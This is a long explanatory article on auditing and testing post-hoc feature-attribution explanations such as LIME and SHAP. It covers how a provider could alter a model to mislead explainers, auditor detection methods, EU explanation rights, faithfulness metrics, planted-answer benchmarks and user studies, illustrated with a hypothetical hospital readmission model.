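Someone who receives only a decision and an explanation can check whether the two are consistent, but a false explanation can easily pass this check. Suppose a bank rejects a woman because of her gender and tells her that it requires an income of at least $40,000. She earns $35,000, so the explanation fits her case. To disprove it, she would have to find someone who earns less than $40,000 and got the loan. If one customer in a hundred fits that description, she would need the records of about 300 customers for a 95% chance of finding one.

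The bank can also give each applicant a different reason, which makes contradictions rarer. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues looked for individual explanations for 2,634 women who received an unfavorable prediction from the income model. For each woman, they found a rule list that led to the same decision and showed no gap between men and women among similar people.

Baniecki and Biecek describe research showing that a company that runs its model on its own servers and returns only answers can, in theory, hide its true reasons even from users who request several explanations. In experiments, users could detect the manipulation, but only with an impractically large number of queries.

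### What an auditor can do

An auditor who can query the model directly has better options. Carmichael and Scheirer look for probes that get a surprising answer. Their method, a form of *conditional anomaly detection*, finds the real records closest to each probe and compares the model's answers. The score is

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ summarizes the distances to neighbors that got the same answer as the probe, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distances to those that got a different one. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is 4 and $d_{\text{other}}$ is 1, the score is 0.2, which means that the answer is unusual for that part of the data. If the scores of the probes are much lower overall than those of real records, the model probably treats probes differently.

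They tested three honest and five altered models with each explainer. With the right threshold, the method caught every altered model without a false alarm. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, it had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because LIME's probes are so unrealistic that even honest models behave somewhat unusually on them. Results varied by about 0.01 between runs, as much as the width of that range. An auditor with new data would not know the right threshold in advance, so the perfect result for LIME may not carry over.

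The same method can repair an explanation by discarding the suspicious probes. In most tests, this restored the sensitive feature to the explanation. An exception was LIME on the communities data with one decoy, where the share of white residents ranked second more often but did not rank first more often.

The auditor needs only the model's final answers for this, but must collect realistic records, which can be expensive. Carmichael and Scheirer also advise spreading the queries over time so that the owner doesn't notice the audit. They did not test their method on owners who use the manipulation only occasionally, which other research suggests is hard to detect.

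The other defenses make the probes more realistic, so that the model can't easily treat them differently from real records. Slack and colleagues' results support this approach, since both explainers again ranked race first when probes and real records were hard to tell apart.

| Defense | How it works | What the auditor needs besides query access |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling close to real data | Draws the probes from the neighborhood of the input or from a model of the data | Representative records |
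| Knockoff replacements | Fills in removed features with artificial values that keep the dependence between features | Representative records |
| Constrained perturbations | Rejects probes that break stated rules, such as a pregnant man | Rules written by experts, and data in categories |

Baniecki and Biecek report that all three resisted Slack and colleagues' manipulation in experiments, but they give no success rates, so it's hard to say which works best. With constrained perturbations, a large difference between the constrained and the ordinary explanation can also reveal a manipulated model. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that it's unclear whether sampling from the neighborhood preserves the properties for which people choose SHAP.

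None of these methods helps against a provider who picks the most convenient of several accurate explanations. Goethals and colleagues recommend that regulators require providers to disclose the explainer and its settings, and that independent auditors examine both the model and its explanations. Disclosure works best if the provider has to commit to the explainer, the settings and the random seed before seeing any results. Disclosure doesn't reveal an altered model, so the auditor still needs query access.

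### What EU law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision affects them significantly. Its non-binding introduction mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but lawyers have long disagreed about how much the binding text requires. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. An invented reason would not meet that standard, but someone still has to prove that it is false.

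Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers certain high-risk systems whose decisions seriously affect a person's health, safety or fundamental rights, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Most of the Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for some of them to August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It is less clear when people can use the right to an explanation, because it is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on which systems count as high-risk.

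Neither right specifies an explanation method, a maximum error or a test of the explainer. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues described the lack of a definition of a "valid explanation" as a loophole for dishonest companies. The Court's ruling makes it harder to exploit this loophole with invented reasons, but a company could still choose which accurate reasons to give and argue that they are the main ones. French law is more specific about decisions by public bodies. Since 2016, citizens have been able to ask for the data and parameters that an algorithm used in their case and, where appropriate, the parameters' weights. An auditor with access to the model can check these more easily than a list of reasons.

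## How can practitioners test an explanation before relying on it?

In a hypothetical hospital, a model predicts which patients will return within 30 days of discharge, and SHAP ranks the admission ward above diagnosis, age and previous admissions. The ranking may be right, since frail patients are concentrated on certain wards. But at least six faults could also produce it, and each needs a different test.

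### Finding the cause

| Step | Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Unstable explainer.* Random sampling put the ward first by chance. | Rerun the explainer with new seeds and more samples. | The ward's rank changes between runs. |
| 2 | *Tampering.* The supplier used the ward to hide another factor, such as insurance. | Recompute the explanation with the hospital's own background data, and compare the model's answers for synthetic and real patients. | The ward loses its lead, or the model treats synthetic patients differently from similar real ones. |
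| 3 | *Poor fit.* Some wards have few patients, and the model memorized which of them returned. | Shuffle the ward column in the training data and in new data. | Accuracy falls on the training data but hardly changes on new patients. |
| 4 | *Suppressor.* Return rates are equal, but the wards' blood analyzers give different readings, and the model uses the ward to correct for this. | Compare return rates across wards, then refit the model without the ward. | The rates are equal, but accuracy on new patients falls without the ward. |
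| 5 | *Correlated features.* Ward and diagnosis go together, so the explainer asks about newborns on the geriatric ward. | Shuffle the ward only among patients with similar diagnoses and ages. | The ward's importance nearly disappears. |
| 6 | *Artifact.* The database counts scheduled visits as readmissions. | Read a sample of records, correct the labels and retrain. | The ward's importance disappears after the correction. |

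The order mostly depends on each test's duration divided by its chance of finding the cause, with the smallest result first. This saves the most time if there is only one cause and every test is reliable. Rerunning the explainer might take 15 minutes and have a 10% chance of finding the cause, which gives 150 minutes. Reading records might take two working days (960 minutes) and have a 40% chance, which gives 2,400 minutes. The reruns therefore come first, even though they are less likely to find the cause.

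The check for tampering comes early because an altered model can produce misleading outputs for synthetic patients, which would also invalidate the shuffling tests in steps 3 and 5. A hospital that trained the model and ran the explainer itself can skip step 2. An analyst who already knows that the database mixes scheduled and emergency visits should go straight to the records.

Suppose the hospital did train its own model. The ward ranks first in all 20 reruns, and shuffling it lowers accuracy on new patients too. The return rate is 14% on most wards but 62% on the cancer day ward, so the ward is not a pure suppressor. Shuffling it among similar patients still lowers accuracy. Somebody then reads the records and finds that 310 of the day ward's 500 patients came back within 30 days, 240 of them for scheduled chemotherapy. Without those visits the rate is 70 out of 500, or 14%, as on most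 other wards. The hospital should correct the labels, retrain the model and repeat the quick tests, because one fault can hide another.

Some results are ambiguous. In step 4, one of the two features in a pure interaction gives the same result as a suppressor. In step 5, the ward's importance also falls if diagnosis carries the same information, so a drop doesn't show that impossible patients caused the original score. If none of the six tests finds a problem, the ward probably carries information about patients or their care, but moving patients to another ward wouldn't necessarily keep them out of the hospital.

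Nobody would have started this search if SHAP had ranked previous admissions first. *Unifying VXAI* warns that a flawed explainer applied to a flawed model can produce a plausible explanation. For instance, the model might rely on the chemotherapy visits while an explainer with too few samples happens to rank previous admissions first. It therefore makes sense to run the quick tests on explanations that look right too. Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first, partly because developers can do it without recruiting users.

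### Removing the highest-ranked features

Most general tests of faithfulness remove features and measure how the prediction changes. A *deletion curve* plots the prediction as features are removed from the full input, from most to least important. An *insertion curve* plots the prediction as features are added in the same order to an empty or blurred input. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls quickly and the insertion curve rises quickly.

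Suppose the model gives a patient a 60% risk. Replacing a feature with its average lowers the risk by 25 points for the ward, 10 for previous admissions, 5 for age and 5 for diagnosis, and these effects add up. Removing the features in the correct order, largest effect first, gives risks of 60, 35, 25, 20 and 15%, and this deletion curve averages about 29%. In the reverse order, it averages about 46%. The insertion curve averages about 46% for the correct order and 29% for the reverse. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, giving about +16 points for the correct order and −16 for the reverse.

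The result depends on what replaces a removed feature, so that paper tests image explainers with two kinds of replacement. The size of the change matters too. *Infidelity*, one of the metrics that Sarpong and Commey review, is the average squared error when the scores $\phi$ predict the effect of subtracting a change $I$ from the input:

$$E\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

For $f=x^2$ at $x=1$, the gradient is 2, while integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give a score of 1. Reducing $x$ by $I=0.1$ lowers the output by 0.19. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.2, which is closer than the 0.1 predicted by integrated gradients. With $I=1$, the output falls by 1, which integrated gradients predict exactly, while the gradient predicts 2. A developer can therefore favor either method by choosing the size of the change.

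Removing features also creates unfamiliar inputs, such as a photograph with grey squares, and the prediction may fall because the input is strange. *Remove and retrain* (ROAR) avoids this by masking the features the explanation ranks highest in all the data and training a new model. If the explanation is good, accuracy should fall further than after masking features at random. *Keep and retrain* masks everything except the top features. Both methods take a lot of computation, since testing three explainers at five levels of masking with three seeds requires 45 training runs.

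Another drawback of retraining is that it produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. The new model may use diagnosis in place of the ward and lose little accuracy, which would count against an explanation that correctly named the ward as a feature the original model used. *Unifying VXAI* cautions that redundant features can make removal tests misleading as well.

### Why removal tests favor suppressors

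Suppressor variables also score well on both kinds of test. Adding a weak predictor to the earlier suppressor example shows this. Let $Y$ be +1 for patients who return and −1 for the others. $X_1$ is a blood test equal to $Y$ plus noise. $X_2$ is the calibration error of the ward's analyzer, which is unrelated to $Y$ but has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in $X_1$. $X_3$ is a second test, equal to $Y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. The best model with all three features is right 95.5% of the time.

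| Feature | Accuracy with this feature alone | Accuracy after replacing it with its average | Accuracy after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_2$, the calibration error | 50% | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| $X_3$, the weak predictor | 63.1% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Removing features, with or without retraining the model, therefore favors an explainer that ranks $X_2$ above $X_3$, although only $X_3$ predicts who will return. Wilming and colleagues show for their linear example that removing the suppressor increases the squared error whenever the suppressor correlates with the noise in the informative feature. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these metrics have the same limitations as the explainers they are meant to evaluate.

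That ranking is still right about which features the model relies on, but a good faithfulness score is not evidence that the highlighted features predict the outcome.

A faithfulness test should also check the sign of a score if practitioners plan to act on it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features by changing those features and measuring the effect. For a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the features, the scores were only weakly correlated with the size of the effect (0.26). Their correlation with its direction, meaning whether strengthening a feature raised or lowered the output, was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probe's own weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

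### Benchmarks with a planted answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real patient, so researchers build data sets in which they set the correct explanation themselves. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped predict the label. In a second version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in a third, no picture did. The team trained networks on each version and measured how much importance five attribution methods gave to the watermarked area.

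The area scored hardly any higher for networks trained on the first version, though it should have scored much higher if the maps showed what the networks had learned. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the score, while the watermark's relationship to the label during training explained at most 3%. Maps from networks that had never seen a watermark still highlighted it, much as an edge detector would. Clark and colleagues used absolute values, which can make maps from different networks look more alike, so signed scores might have separated the networks better.

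Ordinary accuracy tests did reveal the problem. The networks trained on the first version had an AUC of 0.92 on similar pictures, but only 0.79 on pictures in which the watermark was equally common among cats and dogs. The finding also means that the highlighted source tag in the famous horse photographs is, by itself, weak evidence that the model relied on the tag. The stronger evidence is that editing the tag changed the prediction.

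A test with a planted answer still needs a definition of the correct score. *XAI-Units* (2025) calculates its correct scores by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually 0, so the benchmark depends on the choice of baseline, as a removal test does. Under this rule, replacing either feature of the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with 0 lowers the output by 1, so each feature should score 1, but the Shapley value of each is 1/2. An explainer can therefore lose points on such a test even if its scores are correct under a different definition.

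Some benchmarks score an explanation by comparing it with human annotations, such as a box drawn around a bird. *Unifying VXAI* objects that a model may not use the evidence a person would use. If the model relies on the sky, a faithful map will miss the box and get a low score. An explainer that always highlights the center of the picture may do well, because photographers tend to put birds there. For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a better procedure. Researchers plant a telltale word, confirm that the model relies on it, and only then check whether the explainer finds it.

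Results on planted data may not carry over to real data. Günther and colleagues conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data. Benchmarks with simple planted rules may therefore be too easy. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which tested explainers on planted suppressors, notes that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

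The hospital could do this with its own records. It would keep the real patients' features, which preserves the relationship between ward and diagnosis, and generate artificial outcomes from a rule that ignores the ward. It would then train the usual model, run the usual explainer and repeat the process 100 times. Suppose the explainer ranks the ward first in 20 of these runs, and in 90 of another 100 runs in which the rule includes the ward. It is then 4.5 times as likely to rank the ward first when the ward matters as when it doesn't. If the analyst initially thought there was a 10% chance that the ward mattered, a first-place ranking raises that chance to only 33%. Unlike a published benchmark of birds and dogs, the simulation gives the hospital an error rate for its own kind of data, although that rate is only as reliable as the rules used to generate the outcomes.

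### When explainers disagree, and when they agree

The low correlations between six explainers' rankings, mentioned earlier, come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). That study also found that practitioners had no principled way to resolve such disagreements. Bove and colleagues mention that some people choose the most popular method.

Since explainers can disagree simply because they answer different questions, Sarpong and Commey propose four steps before anybody reports a disagreement:

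1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. One may be explaining a probability and the other the weighted sum behind it.
2. Compare their baselines and the way they fill in missing features.
3. Measure each method's sampling error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if it remains when all of these match.

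They add that a disagreement caused by different choices reflects the choices and not the model. This is slightly overstated, because an analyst who knows which choices differ can learn from the disagreement. For example, if the ward scores high with marginal sampling and low with conditional sampling, the gap shows that the ward depends on other features, so the analyst should check for impossible patients.

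Agreement between explanation methods is easy to overrate. LIME, SHAP with marginal sampling and permutation importance can all rank the ward first because all three run the model on cases such as newborns on the geriatric ward. They can also all credit the same suppressor. In some networks, one version of LRP is the same calculation as the gradient multiplied by the input, so their agreement counts as a single result. Comparing methods with different weaknesses is more informative. For the ward, these could be SHAP, a model trained without the ward variable, and a plain table of return rates.

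### Do people make better decisions?

A faithful explanation can still fail to help anybody. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) describes an experiment in which 320 people judged whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everybody saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw a heatmap or three similar training images.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
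|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from a search for the smallest sufficient region | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap from a tool that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The percentages measure how often people judged correctly on a mixture that included deliberately altered images. On everyday objects, similar images helped more than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, the similar images and one type of heatmap significantly reduced people's accuracy. A heatmap unrelated to the classifier was about as useful as Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues also found that three automatic scores, which measure how well a heatmap matches a human-drawn box, correlated poorly with the accuracy of people working with the classifier.

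Studies of whether explanations help users have had mixed results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate if they had heatmaps than if they didn't. Those with heatmaps were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. The paper also cites studies in which explanations made people more likely to follow a machine blindly, or made teams perform worse. In another study, users reported as much trust when given explanations without any content as when given real ones, so asking users whether they trust an explanation is a poor test.

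Explanations can raise users' average accuracy even when they lead users to accept more of a model's wrong predictions. Suppose the readmission model is right about 80% of patients. Without explanations, nurses accept 85% of its correct predictions and reject 40% of its wrong ones, so they are right in 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 76% of cases. With explanations, they accept 95% of the correct predictions but reject only 20% of the wrong ones. They are then right in 80% of cases, so the explanations seem to help. At another hospital, where the model is right about only 60% of patients, nurses with the same acceptance and rejection rates would be right in 67% of cases without explanations and 65% with them.

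A trial should therefore report acceptance separately for correct and wrong predictions. It should also include a group that sees a sham explanation, such as one for a different patient, to test whether the explanation's content affects acceptance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 76% to 80%, the hospital would need about 1,700 independent decisions per group. Few hospitals will run such a trial for every model, but it is the most direct test of an explanation meant to improve decisions.

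### Choosing tests and reporting them

*Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of methods for evaluating explanations, covered 1,459 papers, found 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The most common approach was comparing the explanation with a known answer, which appeared in 119 sources. Removing features in order of importance appeared in 75. Eighteen groups directly measure whether an explanation matches the model, but only two measure whether it stays the same across repeated runs or settings.

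Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score. The review recommends using several metrics that measure different things, running each with more than one reasonable setting, and comparing the results with those of a random explanation. It also warns against judging an explanation by a quantity that the explainer was designed to maximize. The review did not test the metrics against one another, but Sarpong and Commey cite a study that compared some faithfulness metrics and found that the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another.

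Sarpong and Commey's checklist for reporting additive feature scores has ten items. The last column shows how the hospital might fill it in.

| What to report | Readmission model |
|---|---|
| Model, training data and the output explained | Decision trees trained on past admissions; log-odds of return within 30 days |
| What counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed | Ward as one feature, not 40 yes-or-no columns; signed scores |
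| Baseline or background data | 1,000 random past admissions |
| What it means for a feature to be missing | Marginal sampling |
| Path or sampling design | 5,000 sampled combinations of features per patient |
| Axioms that hold and don't hold | Scores add up to the prediction minus the average, apart from sampling error |
| Approximation error and random seeds | Ward first in 20 of 20 runs |
| Result of a sanity check | Scores change when the model learns from shuffled outcomes |
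| One faithfulness metric and one stability metric | Insertion and deletion scores; change in scores for similar patients |
| Known failures that may apply | Ward depends on diagnosis, so some synthetic patients are impossible |

A completed checklist lets readers repeat the analysis and see which question the scores answer. The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. It doesn't set a minimum score, and none of its ten items covers whether the labels are right, so the hospital could complete it without discovering the chemotherapy visits.

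### Should a definition of correctness come first?

Haufe and colleagues think that tests like these address only a symptom of the underlying problem, which is that researchers usually invent an algorithm first and look for uses afterward. LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which features it ought to highlight, so whatever it highlighted counted as important. Haufe and colleagues would start by asking what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and design a method to solve it. They would then analyze the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers, and leave improvements such as greater stability for last.

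Their rule that an important feature must be statistically associated with the outcome is one such formal requirement. They call it the *statistical association property*. For a feature $X_j$ with score $e_j$ and an outcome $Y$, it is

$$e_j\neq0\ \Rightarrow\ X_j\not\perp Y$$

"The model uses this feature" is too vague because it can be true under one definition and false under another. Suppose that a blood reading is $X_1=Y-X_2$, where $Y$ is the true level and $X_2$ is the analyzer's error. The best model computes $X_1+X_2$, which equals $Y$ exactly. By one definition, the model uses $X_2$ because it appears in the formula. But if we define use by how the output responds to real changes in the feature, the model does not use $X_2$, because when the analyzer's error grows by 1, the reading falls by 1 and the output stays the same.

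A formal definition can also show that the available data can't answer a question. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that recommending actions to change an outcome generally requires complete knowledge of the causal structure, which observations alone can't supply. A hospital that wants to know which change in care would prevent readmissions would therefore need an experiment or further causal assumptions, and could stop comparing explainers.

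Hatherley and colleagues object on practical grounds that doctors' accounts of their own decisions often don't match how they reached them, yet colleagues find those accounts useful. Simplified scientific models are also literally false but help people understand and predict. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) similarly argues that approximate explanations are legitimate in science if they lead to hypotheses that researchers then test. It also cites proofs that finding explanations that are both readable and faithful is computationally intractable for most nontrivial models, so anyone who insists on perfect explanations may never get them.

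This objection is convincing when somebody can measure the benefit directly. If radiologists find more lesions with heatmaps, a hospital has a reason to use them before anybody agrees on what a correct heatmap is. But that result is specific to the task and provides little evidence about SHAP scores for readmissions. Oh's defense likewise depends on a later test of each hypothesis. An auditor who must decide whether a model treats patients unfairly often has no such outcome to check. Here Haufe and colleagues have the better argument, because the auditor can't test the explanation without a definition of unfair use.
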